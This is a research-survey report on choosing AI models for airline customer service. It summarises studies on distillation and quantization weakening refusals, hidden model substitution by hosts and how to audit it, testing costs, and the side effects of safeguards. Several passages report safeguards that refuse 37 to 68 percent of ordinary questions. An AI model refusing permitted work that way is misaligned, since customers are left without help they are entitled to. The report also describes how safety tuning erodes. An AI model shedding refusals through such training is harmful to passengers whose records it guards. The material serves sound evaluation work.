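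A student model trained only on a teacher's successful refund conversations learns to copy the useful answers but doesn't learn from the teacher when to refuse. Distillation can also weaken any safety tuning the student already had, because learning a narrow new task can erase older skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in three teacher-student pairs. Each teacher had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each student had 2 to 3 billion and had already received safety tuning. The students trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions, learning equally from reference answers and from the teacher's probabilities.

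The format of the training examples made a large difference. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Budathoki and colleagues trained one version of each student on examples with these markers and one on examples without them, then tested both in the normal chat format. For each student, the table gives the test with the largest rise in the share of harmful requests answered.

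| Student | Test | Before distillation | Trained without chat markers | Trained with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The losses were smaller on other tests. On AdvBench, for example, the share of harmful requests that the student models answered rose by two to six percentage points with chat markers.

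One possible reason is that models learn to refuse in the chat format, so harmless training in the same format overwrites that behavior most easily. Measurements inside the student models fit this explanation. On a scale where 1 means no change, the internal direction associated with refusals scored 0.53 in Gemma after training with chat markers and 0.99 after training without them. In Kadadekar's study, by contrast, quantization left this direction almost unchanged.

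When only the teacher or only the student used the markers, Gemma answered 17 or 18 percent of the harmful requests, almost as few as before distillation. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but these figures suggest that it comes from both the teacher and the student using the markers.

When Gemma trained without the markers, its answers to ordinary instructions improved only from 22.4 to 23.6 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 30.2 when it trained with them. A vendor that judged the two students by usefulness would therefore choose the less safe one. Training on an even mix of the two formats raised the score to 29.6, but Gemma still answered 38.9 percent of the harmful requests. The safer student also needs chat markers in use. When tested without them, it answered 41.0 percent of the harmful requests.

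The study covers only general instructions, and the researchers trained small add-on sets of parameters instead of whole models. Training on an airline's refund conversations could do more or less damage to safety.

### Distilling safe answers can backfire

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding refusals to the training examples could make distilled models safer. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, which usually answered safely, and trained three smaller models on its answers. They then tested the smaller models with 3,150 other harmful prompts, to which o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers 3.1 percent of the time. The last column in the table shows results for the smaller models when trained only on o1-mini's simple refusals.

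| Student | Before distillation | All of the teacher's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the answers made Gemma and Qwen less safe, while Llama's small increase could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think much of the damage came from answers that were safe but came close to a harmful subject, such as discussions of controversial history or explanations of why one reply was safer than another. An AI judge put about a third of o1-mini's answers in this group. When the researchers removed them, Llama and Qwen became safer than before distillation, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety.

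A large model can discuss a sensitive request while withholding the dangerous part. A smaller model trained to copy such answers may learn to discuss the request without learning what to withhold. For example, an airline's large model might explain to a stranger how the airline protects a booking without revealing anything about that booking. A small model trained on many such answers could learn to talk about other people's bookings.

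Simple refusals aren't a complete remedy, because all three student models also got worse at arithmetic word problems and stayed worse after the researchers cleaned up the data. Llama's accuracy fell from 70.4 to 61.5 percent with simple refusals only. An airline would have to check that its safer agent could still calculate refunds correctly.

Larger students also became less safe. After training on all of the teacher's answers, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 8.4 points in Llama 2 13B, 6.8 points in Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 points in Qwen3 14B. The two Gemma models differ greatly in size but both became much less safe, so a model's design and earlier training may matter more than its number of parameters.

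### Unsafe habits that pass through harmless text

A student model can also pick up a bad trait that doesn't appear in its training examples. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, to five degrees. Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless questions, and a fresh copy of its original model then trained on the answers. Control students trained on answers from the intact teachers.

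König and colleagues measured how much of the damage passed from teacher to student by dividing the student's increase in compliance with harmful requests by the teacher's. The most heavily weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 4 for the intact one. Its student complied with 60, compared with 6 for the control student. The transfer ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61, meaning that about three fifths of the damage passed to the student through harmless text.

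Less of the teacher's compliance transferred to the student in Llama. A student trained on a teacher that complied with 45 of the 100 requests complied with only 5. The student of the most heavily weakened teacher complied with 33, a ratio of 0.32, but this ratio is less reliable because 19 percent of that teacher's answers were nonsense. Qwen showed no similar threshold below which little compliance transferred. When its teacher complied with 23 requests, the student complied with 12.

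A developer therefore can't be sure that a student will be safe just by checking that its training examples are harmless. The danger is probably greatest when teacher and student start from the same base model, because earlier research suggests that such traits may not pass between very different models. It also requires a compromised teacher, so a vendor that distils a carefully tested frontier model faces less risk than an airline that downloads a stranger's altered version of an open-weight model and trains a smaller model from the same family on its answers. König and colleagues used teachers and students of the same size, so their ratios may not hold when the student is much smaller. Their test also used only 100 harmful requests and one AI judge.

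### Vendors' own small models

In most of these experiments, researchers compress or retrain a finished model and test it without further safety work. A vendor can tune a small model for safety after distilling it, test the result and delay the release if refusals have disappeared. The cheap repairs and the gains from simple refusals suggest that a developer can prevent or reverse much of the damage.

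Google trained Gemma 2 2B by distillation and then tuned it for safety. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it gave unsafe answers to 5.0 percent of harmful prompts. The rate rose to 21.6 percent after they distilled another model's answers into it. A distilled model can therefore reliably refuse harmful requests if its vendor tunes it for safety after distillation, but retraining by someone else can weaken that tuning.

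The results apply more directly to hosts and deployers that compress an open-weight model after its release. The vendor ran its safety tests on the original model, not the version that passengers talk to, and the host may not disclose that it has quantized the model. An airline that relies on the model to protect passenger records should be especially careful with four-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. Rounding errors in the model do not affect refund limits that the airline enforces in code.

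None of these experiments compares the same commercial model before compression, after compression and after the final safety tuning, which is the most useful missing evidence about vendors' own products. They also test no quantized model with more than 13 billion parameters and no distilled student with more than 14 billion, so they can't show whether the damage is smaller in the much larger models that vendors sell.

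Customer service also needs a different test. Researchers could run the same support agent, with the same instructions and tools, at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. Simulated impostors would ask for passenger records and undeserved refunds over many turns and in several languages. Researchers would count harmful tool calls as well as harmful replies.

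## Can buyers tell how safe a model is?

An airline can partly check how safe a model is before buying it. For less than a dollar, it can often check whether a host is really running the open-weight model it advertises. For about $7, it can hold 3,000 test conversations with a cheap model, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But rarer failures are much harder to find. Audits can also miss a four-bit version of a model, and few published tests cover refunds or passenger records.

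### Why a host might swap the model

A host can save money by running a cheaper version of the model it advertises. At four bits instead of 16, for example, a model with 70 billion parameters fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory instead of two, so a host that switches without telling buyers can use half as many chips and charge the same price. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host may also redirect requests because the advertised model is overloaded, perhaps without meaning to cheat. Buyers may not notice a drop in quality, since some four-bit models refuse fewer harmful requests but answer ordinary questions as well as before.

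### How to catch a swapped model

Cai and colleagues tried several ways to check which model a host is running, mostly against eight-bit versions of the advertised one.

| Method | What the auditor does | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Trains a program to tell the two versions' answers apart | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing |
| Identity questions | Asks the model who it is | Reveals the model family, but not its size or precision |
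| Benchmarks | Compares scores on public tests | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 on a knowledge test, its eight-bit version 77.8 |
| Exact comparison | Turns off random word choice and compares answers | Hosts' answers never fully matched the auditor's own copy |
| Token probabilities | Compares the host's reported probabilities with its own copy's | The most sensitive method, but many hosts don't report them |

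They also tested a statistical method called model equality testing. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to its own copy of the model, then compares pairs of answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. If the models are identical, the host's answers should resemble the copy's answers as much as the copy's answers resemble each other. To see whether chance could explain a gap, the auditor shuffles the answers' source labels 1,000 times and checks how often a gap that large appears. With small models, this method detected a complete switch to an eight-bit version less than 20 percent of the time. It did better with large ones, but when the host used the eight-bit version for only a fifth of requests, the detection rate fell to about 5 percent, the same as the false alarm rate.

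A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions and answer only those with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using ordinary questions from real users. The auditor sends each of 100 questions once to the host and 100 times to its own copy of the real model. To score how unusual the words in each answer are, the auditor uses its copy to rank all possible next tokens by likelihood, then averages the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.

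The auditor then compares the host's answer to each question with the copy's 100 answers. An answer more unusual than 72 of them gets the value 0.72. If the host runs the same model, the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten of the 100 values in each tenth of the range. The auditor suspects the host if chance would produce a spread at least as uneven as the one observed less than 5 percent of the time.

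Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from zero to 100 percent and averaged the detection rates. A test no better than chance would average about 5 percent.

| Alteration | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit version | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Four-bit version | 39% | 64% | 59% |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions | 86–89% | Not tested | 89–90% |

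The test is best at finding the most dangerous alteration, and the eight-bit versions it misses are usually the less harmful ones.

Auditing is harder because honest hosts run the same model with different settings, such as how randomly it picks words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this. The test measures how unlikely each answer is according to the auditor's copy of the model, corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, and counts those that still stand out. When a host answered 10 percent of requests with another model, the test needed only 200 requests to detect the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The two older tests, adjusted for the same range of settings, never detected it in the main comparisons. The requests cost at most 16 cents, and scoring the answers takes up to eight minutes on one chip.

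A cheap audit could greatly reduce the margin needed to deter hosts from skimping. In the earlier calculation, a host with a 5 percent monthly chance of being caught needed a margin of $0.04 per million tokens. If a single customer ran a monthly audit with a 69 percent chance of catching the host and published the result, a margin of $0.003 would be enough.

But with short answers, the new test flagged endpoints (each one seller's service for one model) that openly ran at four-bit precision in no more than about 1 percent of audits. An airline worried about lost refusals therefore has to test refusals directly. Tests that need the auditor's own copy of the model also work only for open-weight models, so they can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has changed the precision of its own models.

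### How many services deviate

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used a method that doesn't require a copy of the model. When asked to choose at random, models tend to favour certain answers, which differ from model to model. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. He put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models on OpenRouter, for about $34 in all, and compared hosts that sold the same model. He counted a pair of hosts as deviating if their answers differed more than the answers of the most similar 5 percent of pairs of different models.

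Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten gateways, which are services that resell access to several vendors' models. They trained a classifier to recognise each model from its answers to 55 questions. The classifier attributed 97 percent of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service to GPT-5. For answers that gateways sold as GPT-5, the share ranged from 13 to 97 percent.

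*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines unofficial resellers, which offer access to models, often at a discount, in regions where the vendor doesn't sell.

| Audit | What it compared | Share that deviated |
|---|---|---|
| Bruckner | Pairs of hosts selling the same model | 10 of 34 (29%) |
| Lin and colleagues | Gateways selling GPT-5, with under 75% of answers recognised | 4 of 9 (44%) |
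| Zhang and colleagues | Endpoints of three unofficial resellers | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Bruckner also cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 Llama endpoints deviated. These shares measure different things, and when a pair deviates in Bruckner's study, it's unclear which host was at fault. The shares still suggest that an airline buying through an intermediary shouldn't rely on the model's name alone.

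Deviations can affect safety. The resellers' endpoints had harmfulness scores ranging from slightly below those of the official models to nearly twice as high. One of Lin and colleagues' gateways also seemed to lose information in long conversations. After 25 turns, the model it sold as GPT-4o retained what the user had said earlier in only two of five runs, compared with all five on OpenAI's own service. A support agent with that problem could lose track of which booking a passenger had asked it to leave alone.

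### Fraud or a wrong setting

An alarm from an audit doesn't prove fraud. When Zhu and colleagues audited four live endpoints, their own test flagged two. The older equality test also raised an alarm every time it checked a third, Mistral 7B on a service run by Hugging Face. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21 percent.

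Faulty settings can do far more damage than that. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on the free serving software vLLM. Only 218 tool calls worked, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of calling a tool. Fixes raised the number of successful calls to about 1,000.

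Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's own service blocks such calls, but vLLM had no equivalent check. An airline that rents the model from another provider should therefore make sure its own software rejects a refund call in a conversation where refunds aren't allowed.

Moonshot now publishes tests of how accurately hosts run its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the poor results that users reported to wrong settings for generating text. It also describes differences between Moonshot's service and other hosts as widespread, but doesn't say how many hosts are affected. Accurate hosting is possible. In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, all 1,703 tool calls from the host Fireworks had the correct format in November 2025. The full set of newer tests takes about 15 hours on 16 chips, which costs about $480 at $2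 per chip per hour. The tests cover tool calls, images, mathematics and coding, but not refusals.

Zhang and colleagues claim evidence of substitution only when an endpoint's answers match a specific other model, and even then they draw no conclusion about intent. By that standard, the case for deliberate substitution is strongest among unofficial resellers and much weaker for ordinary hosts. Mei and colleagues found that ten of 36 endpoints used four-bit weights, added their own instructions or ignored the requested randomness setting, but most of this was clear from details the hosts had published. A misconfigured agent may be no better for a passenger than a substituted one, but an honest host will want to fix the fault once someone reports it.

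### What published safety tests tell a buyer

An airline that buys directly from the vendor has less reason to doubt which model it is getting, but it still needs to know how safe that model is. OpenAI and Anthropic publish fairly detailed results for their small models, while Google publishes less. For many open-weight models, outside tests such as Lumen-bench are the main source of safety information.

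Vendors publish safety results when they release a model, but they choose the tests, and most of the tests leave out the filters used in deployment. Independent results are easier to trust but often arrive too late, because vendors can replace a model within weeks. Lumen-bench, for example, appeared in October 2026 without results for GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol. An airline choosing a cheap model that November could find independent results mainly for models it was about to stop using.

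An airline's model can also change unexpectedly. Bruckner notes that vendors often list the same model under a dated name, which stays with one version, and a rolling name, which moves to the latest. An airline that uses the rolling name may end up running an agent it hasn't tested. The dated name avoids this, at least until the vendor retires that version.

### How many test conversations are enough

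The airline can fill many of these gaps by testing its own agent. If an agent fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, the chance that *n* independent test conversations show no failure is 0.999 to the power of *n*. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be at most 5 percent:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

As a rule of thumb, the airline divides 3 by the failure rate it wants to rule out. The table uses the earlier refund conversation, which costs 0.23 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 16.6 cents on Claude Fable 5.2.

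| Failure rate to rule out | Failures a day in 120,000 conversations | Tests without a failure | Cost on Haiku | Cost on Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,200 | 300 | $0.70 | $50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 120 | 3,000 | $7 | $500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 30,000 | $70 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 | 300,000 | $700 | $50,000 |

Falling prices make this testing cheaper. Running 3,000 conversations cost $75 on GPT-5.6 Luna at its June price and $7 on GPT-6 Luna in September. These figures exclude the cost of simulating the passengers, judging the answers and paying staff to write the scenarios, with staff probably the largest expense. A judge model that wrongly flags 1 percent of good conversations would also produce 30 false alarms for someone to read.

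If one real failure turns up, the airline needs about 4,700 conversations in total to rule out the same rate. Comparing two models takes even more. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000, the airline needs about 23,500 conversations with each model. Those conversations would cost about $54 on Haiku and $3,900 on Fable. The airline can therefore check cheaply whether a model is very unsafe, but finding out whether a more expensive one is twice as safe takes considerably more work.

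The test conversations also have to be varied. Testing a hundred rewordings of each of 30 requests mostly shows how the agent handles those 30. And a low failure rate with ordinary passengers is weak evidence of how the agent handles attacks.

### What buyers do with partial information

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the lemons problem in an experiment. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin image showed cancer. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and lemons 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

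Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, an accuracy score that exposed two thirds of the lemons but made the rest look good. A final group, with nine lemons in ten, also saw a score for data quality, which exposed them all. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 percent of the time. The parameters of the experiment imply the following success rates for anyone who used an AI system:

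| Lemons in ten | Picking at random | Picking among high accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With six lemons, partial disclosure should therefore turn AI from a bad choice into a good one. With nine, it shouldn't be enough.

The results broadly fit this prediction. Partial disclosure gave participants about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions when there were three lemons and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, partial disclosure added about 0.3, which could be due to chance, while full disclosure added about three.

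With partial information, participants chose better systems but didn't use AI more often. Without any information, they learned little from experience. They relied on AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Even with full disclosure, they handed only 58 percent of their decisions to AI, although they could always find a system that was right 90 percent of the time.

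So partial disclosure improved a market with some lemons, but not one full of them. The experiment can't show more than that about AI safety, because it defined quality as accuracy and data quality. Participants also missed out on a small payment with every mistake, whereas a leaked address may cost an airline nothing. But an airline can test a model thousands of times before choosing it, while participants faced new systems in every round.

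### What a careful buyer can and can't see

A competent airline could afford all of the following checks.

| Question | Check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is the host running the advertised open-weight model? | 200 requests, compared with the airline's own copy | Under $1 |
| Has a quantized model lost refusals? | A few hundred harmful requests before and after | Under $1 for a small model |
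| Do tool calls work properly? | The model vendor's tests for hosts | Up to $480 |
| Does the agent fail in 1 of 1,000 ordinary conversations? | 3,000 simulated conversations | $7 to $500, plus staff |

A buyer who checks can therefore find frequent mistakes with refunds, weak refusals in other languages and many faulty settings. The lemons argument applies to these problems only if airlines don't check.

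The argument that buyers can't tell how safe a model is is more convincing for failures that are rare or that someone has to provoke, such as a leak that happens once in a million conversations or an attack that nobody has tried yet. Unequal treatment is also hard to detect, because the airline would have to compare thousands of conversations for each group of passengers. If the model is closed, the airline can't inspect the precision it runs at or its filters. Monthly tests can show the airline that the agent has changed, but only the vendor knows why.

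## How buyers weigh robustness against price

Companies usually say they choose a model first for its performance and second for its price, while the importance they give to safety varies by survey. But a small difference in safety can justify a large difference in price. If each failure costs an airline $150, a model that costs 40 times as much per chat recovers the extra cost by preventing about three failures in 10,000 chats. A cheap model with added safeguards can be an even better deal, unless the safeguards block too many honest passengers.

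### What buyers say

Most of the surveys come from firms with a financial interest in the results. Menlo Ventures (2025) invests in Anthropic, and ICONIQ, which published *2026 State of AI*, also invests in technology companies. Dataiku (2026) sells a platform that makes it easier to switch between models.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 150 technical decision-makers | Reasons to switch vendors: performance 61%, price 36%, security and compliance 22% |
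| ICONIQ, December 2025 | About 300 executives building AI products | Reliability and accuracy first, cost second |
| Dataiku, February 2026 | 600 chief information officers | 55% had switched models at least once, mainly to cut costs |

The percentages in the first row come from heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Menlo's 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, had a different order, with security and safety at 46 percent, price at 44 percent and performance at 42 percent. Buyers probably didn't lose interest in safety within a year, because the top three answers in 2024 were almost level and "security and safety" may attract more votes than "security and compliance".

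Menlo and Dataiku may disagree about price because Menlo surveyed people who build AI systems, while Dataiku surveyed chief information officers, who also have to defend the budget. When the research firm Futurum asked how companies choose AI vendors, expertise (52 percent) and data handling and privacy controls (51 percent) came ahead of price (45 percent).

None of these answers is exactly about robustness. A buyer who names security or privacy is probably thinking about where the vendor stores customer records, not whether an impostor can persuade the agent to reveal them. Reliability and accuracy come closer because they cover mistaken refunds and false advice.

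Some public bodies must test AI systems regardless of how they weigh robustness against price. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The rule doesn't apply to private companies such as airlines, and it probably doesn't cover a government chatbot that only explains opening hours.

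### What buyers do

Menlo Ventures concludes that companies pay for performance and pass up the savings from older models. Within a month of its release in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had 45 percent of Anthropic's users, while the share of Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83 to 16 percent. But the two models had the same list price, so these users got a better model without paying more per token. Only 11 percent of respondents had changed vendors in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded with the same vendor and 23 percent had kept the model they had.

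Habit also explains some choices. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, conducted for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. It found that 75 percent of Anthropic's customers were running its newest models, compared with 46 percent of OpenAI's. Many OpenAI customers had kept older models that still "work well enough". OpenAI was also the leading vendor for customer support, one of the first uses that large companies adopted. An airline with an old support agent may therefore be missing the safety gains of newer models, regardless of how prices have changed.

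Spending data only loosely fit the claim that buyers put performance first. In Ramp's figures for September 2026, frontier models accounted for about two thirds of spending but less than half of the tokens processed. A company can buy the best model for hard tasks and still send most of its text to cheaper ones, and ICONIQ reports that many companies in its network do this.

Buyers also worry about AI agents without always checking them. In a survey of more than 800 data executives, Dataiku (2025) found that 52 percent had delayed or blocked agents because of concerns about explaining their decisions, but only 19 percent always required agents to "show their work" before approval. A company that skips this check may well skip a test with simulated impostors too, although explainability is not the same as robustness.

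All the surveys with known dates took place before the price cuts of summer 2026, so they can't show whether buyers changed their priorities once a chat on a small model cost a tenth of a cent.

### The price of preventing a failure

Even setting safety aside, a buyer who compares only token prices can pick the wrong model. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that Claude Opus 4.8 was the best value in July, despite a price near the top of the market, because it finished a typical business task for about $2.56. An airline can extend this reasoning by including the cost of failures when it compares models.

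Suppose a chat uses 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, with no caching. At Claude Haiku 5.5's prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the chat costs $0.0006 + $0.0004 = $0.001. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices of $4 and $20, which Anthropic set in September 2026, it costs $0.024 + $0.016 = $0.040, or $0.039 more.

Suppose also that a serious failure, such as a wrong refund or a leaked address, causes $150 of harm on average. This figure is hypothetical, and real losses could range from a few dollars to the cost of a lawsuit. Opus is worth its price if

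reduction in failure rate × loss per failure > extra cost per chat.

Opus must therefore prevent more than $0.039/$150 = 0.00026 failures per chat, or 2.6 per 10,000 chats. If liability rules and customers' reluctance to claim leave the airline with only 30 percent of the loss, each failure costs it $45, and Opus must prevent 8.7 per 10,000.

The table compares three more expensive models with a small one that costs $0.001 per chat, such as Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

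| Model | Cost per chat | Failures to prevent per 10,000 chats, full loss | Failures to prevent per 10,000 chats, 30% of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.020 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.040 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.080 | 5.3 | 17.6 |

If Opus prevented five failures per 10,000 chats, it would avoid 7.5 cents of harm per chat for 3.9 cents, which is a good deal for the airline and its passengers together. But an airline that bears 30 percent of the loss would save only 2.25 cents, so it would buy Haiku.

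Price cuts have made it cheaper to choose the more robust model. They narrowed the price gap between OpenAI's Sol and Luna, so at the end of September 2026 Sol had to prevent only 1.3 failures per 10,000 chats to be worth its higher price, down from 2.9 in June. The smaller gap helps passengers only if Sol is actually safer than Luna.

Finding out which model is safer takes a large test, but the tokens are affordable. Distinguishing a failure rate of 5 per 10,000 chats from one of 2.4 per 10,000 would take about 86,000 chats with each model. That would cost roughly $3,500 for Haiku and Opus together, which is less than the extra $4,680 the airline would pay to run one day's 120,000 chats on Opus.

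### Compared with a human agent

The price gap between the models looks much smaller when compared with wages. Suppose a human agent costs the airline $24 an hour and handles four chats an hour, or $6 per chat. Replacing the agent with either Haiku or Opus would cut that cost by more than 99 percent. The $0.039 gap is also only about 4 percent of the $0.99 Intercom charges for each resolution by Fin.

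If a chat handled by a human costs $6, Opus covers its extra cost over Haiku by resolving 65 more chats per 10,000 without human help, even if it is no safer. An airline may therefore buy Opus to save on wages, with any added robustness for passengers as a side effect. If Haiku resolves just as many chats, only a difference in safety can justify paying more for Opus.

### Adding safeguards to a cheap model

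The airline can also keep the cheap model and spend some of the savings on safeguards. An obvious first step is a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, which sharply reduced harmful actions in Lumen-bench and costs almost nothing. Other safeguards, however, can have serious side effects.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 safeguards on six small open-weight models. They measured how often each model answered harmful requests, refused ordinary questions and solved maths problems. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2 7B.

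| Safeguard | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary questions refused | Maths problems solved | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 1.6% | 80% | 1.0× |
| Perplexity filter: blocks improbable wording | 14.0% | 43.3% | 80% | 1.1× |
| Llama Guard: a second model checks the answer | 14.0% | 3.2% | 80% | 1.0× |
| Self-Defend: the model first judges the request | 0.5% | 36.6% | 50% | 1.0× |
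| Intention Analysis: the model first works out what the user wants | 9.0% | 9.8% | 30% | 0.9× |
| SmoothLLM: the model answers several altered copies | 11.0% | 3.5% | 72% | 5.8× |

Self-Defend stopped nearly all harmful answers, but it also refused more than a third of ordinary questions. Results varied greatly between models. With Self-Defend, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 4.4 percent of ordinary questions and solved as many maths problems as before, while Mistral 7B refused 67.7 percent. An airline therefore can't rely on another company's experience with the same safeguard.

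The perplexity filter is hard to justify as a default for general assistants, although Zhang and colleagues recommend it because it is cheap and leaves test scores almost unchanged. The filter refused 43 to 45 percent of ordinary questions on every model, while harmful answers fell by only 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points. A looser setting might refuse fewer questions, but it would be even less effective against plainly worded harmful requests.

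Llama Guard did well on maths, but with Qwen2, accuracy fell from 49 to 15 percent on health questions and from 31 to 10 percent on law questions. An airline that tested this filter only on refund arithmetic could miss that it blocks questions about medical equipment or passengers' rights.

The extra computing is a smaller problem than the delays and needless refusals a safeguard can cause. SmoothLLM used about six times as many input and output tokens as Qwen2 alone. If it did the same to the airline's chat, the cost on Haiku would rise from $0.001 to $0.006, still far below Opus at $0.040, but passengers would wait almost six times as long for an answer. If a safeguard wrongly refuses 1 percent of chats and staff take them over at $6 each, the airline pays an average of $0.06 per chat, which is more than the gap between Haiku and Opus.

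The harmful requests in this test were mostly direct, while SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter are better suited to attacks that insert strange strings of characters, so the results may understate the value of these two defenses. The models were also small and old, and the test didn't cover tools or long conversations.

### Letting code choose the next step

An airline can instead limit what the model has to decide. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond IVR* using JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations in online shopping, loans and telecommunications. They work for Observe.AI, which sells contact-centre software.

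Researchers compared two ways of giving an agent the company's rules. One agent received the whole procedure and every tool in a single long prompt, while the other received only the instructions and tools for the current step. For the second agent, ordinary code read the result of each tool call and chose the next step. An airline could use such code to hide the refund tool until the passenger has passed an identity check and the fare rules allow a refund.

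A conversation scored zero if the agent skipped a tool call, added an extra one or made the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score was the share of details in the calls that were correct, such as the customer number.

| Model | One long prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

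GPT-4o mini followed the rules better when prompted step by step than GPT-4o did with one long prompt, although it cost about 6 percent as much per token. Llama 3.3 still did badly when prompted step by step, so a good workflow doesn't make every cheap model follow the rules well.

For the two GPT models, nearly all the improvement came from conversations in which something went wrong. When every tool worked and the customer supplied all the details, GPT-4o mini scored 0.720 with the long prompt and 0.718 step by step. When a tool failed, its score rose from 0.326 to 0.816, because the code stopped it from continuing as if the call had worked. When the customer left out a detail, its score rose only from 0.263 to 0.414. The two weaker models also improved when nothing went wrong, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.234 to 0.504 and Llama 3.3 from 0.237 to 0.311.

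A structured workflow doesn't catch a wrong value in a permitted step. In JourneyBench, both kinds of agent sometimes copied an example from a tool's description, such as a credit score of 700, instead of using the customer's real score of 720. An airline's agent could similarly request a refund at the right moment but for the wrong amount. The simulated customers cooperated, so JourneyBench doesn't measure resistance to manipulation. Some lost points came from mistakes by the model that played the customer.

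Observe.AI uses this design for more than 6,000 calls a day, so it is practical. The airline mainly needs staff time for it, because someone has to turn the airline's rules into steps and update the steps whenever the rules change.

### Checking actions against company rules

A separate model can check whether the agent's actions follow the company's rules, but general safety filters do this poorly. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) asked various models whether a list of an agent's actions on a website broke a given rule. Versions of Llama Guard were right 42 to 58 percent of the time. About 58 percent of the examples in the full benchmark contained no violation, so a program that approved everything would have done as well or better.

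Wen and colleagues then trained a small model, PolicyGuard-4B, on about 50,000 such examples. It was right 90.1 percent of the time and took 22.5 milliseconds per check. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same, at 89.8 percent, but took more than a second. On a chip that costs $2 an hour and stays busy, ten checks with PolicyGuard cost about a hundredth of a cent.

Missed violations, the dangerous kind of error, made up 90.3 percent of its mistakes. That implies it misses roughly one violation in five. It had particular trouble noticing when a final confirmation was missing and applying rules that depend on several actions together, such as a spending limit that purchases exceed only in total. An airline that caps a passenger's total compensation should therefore add up the payments in code.

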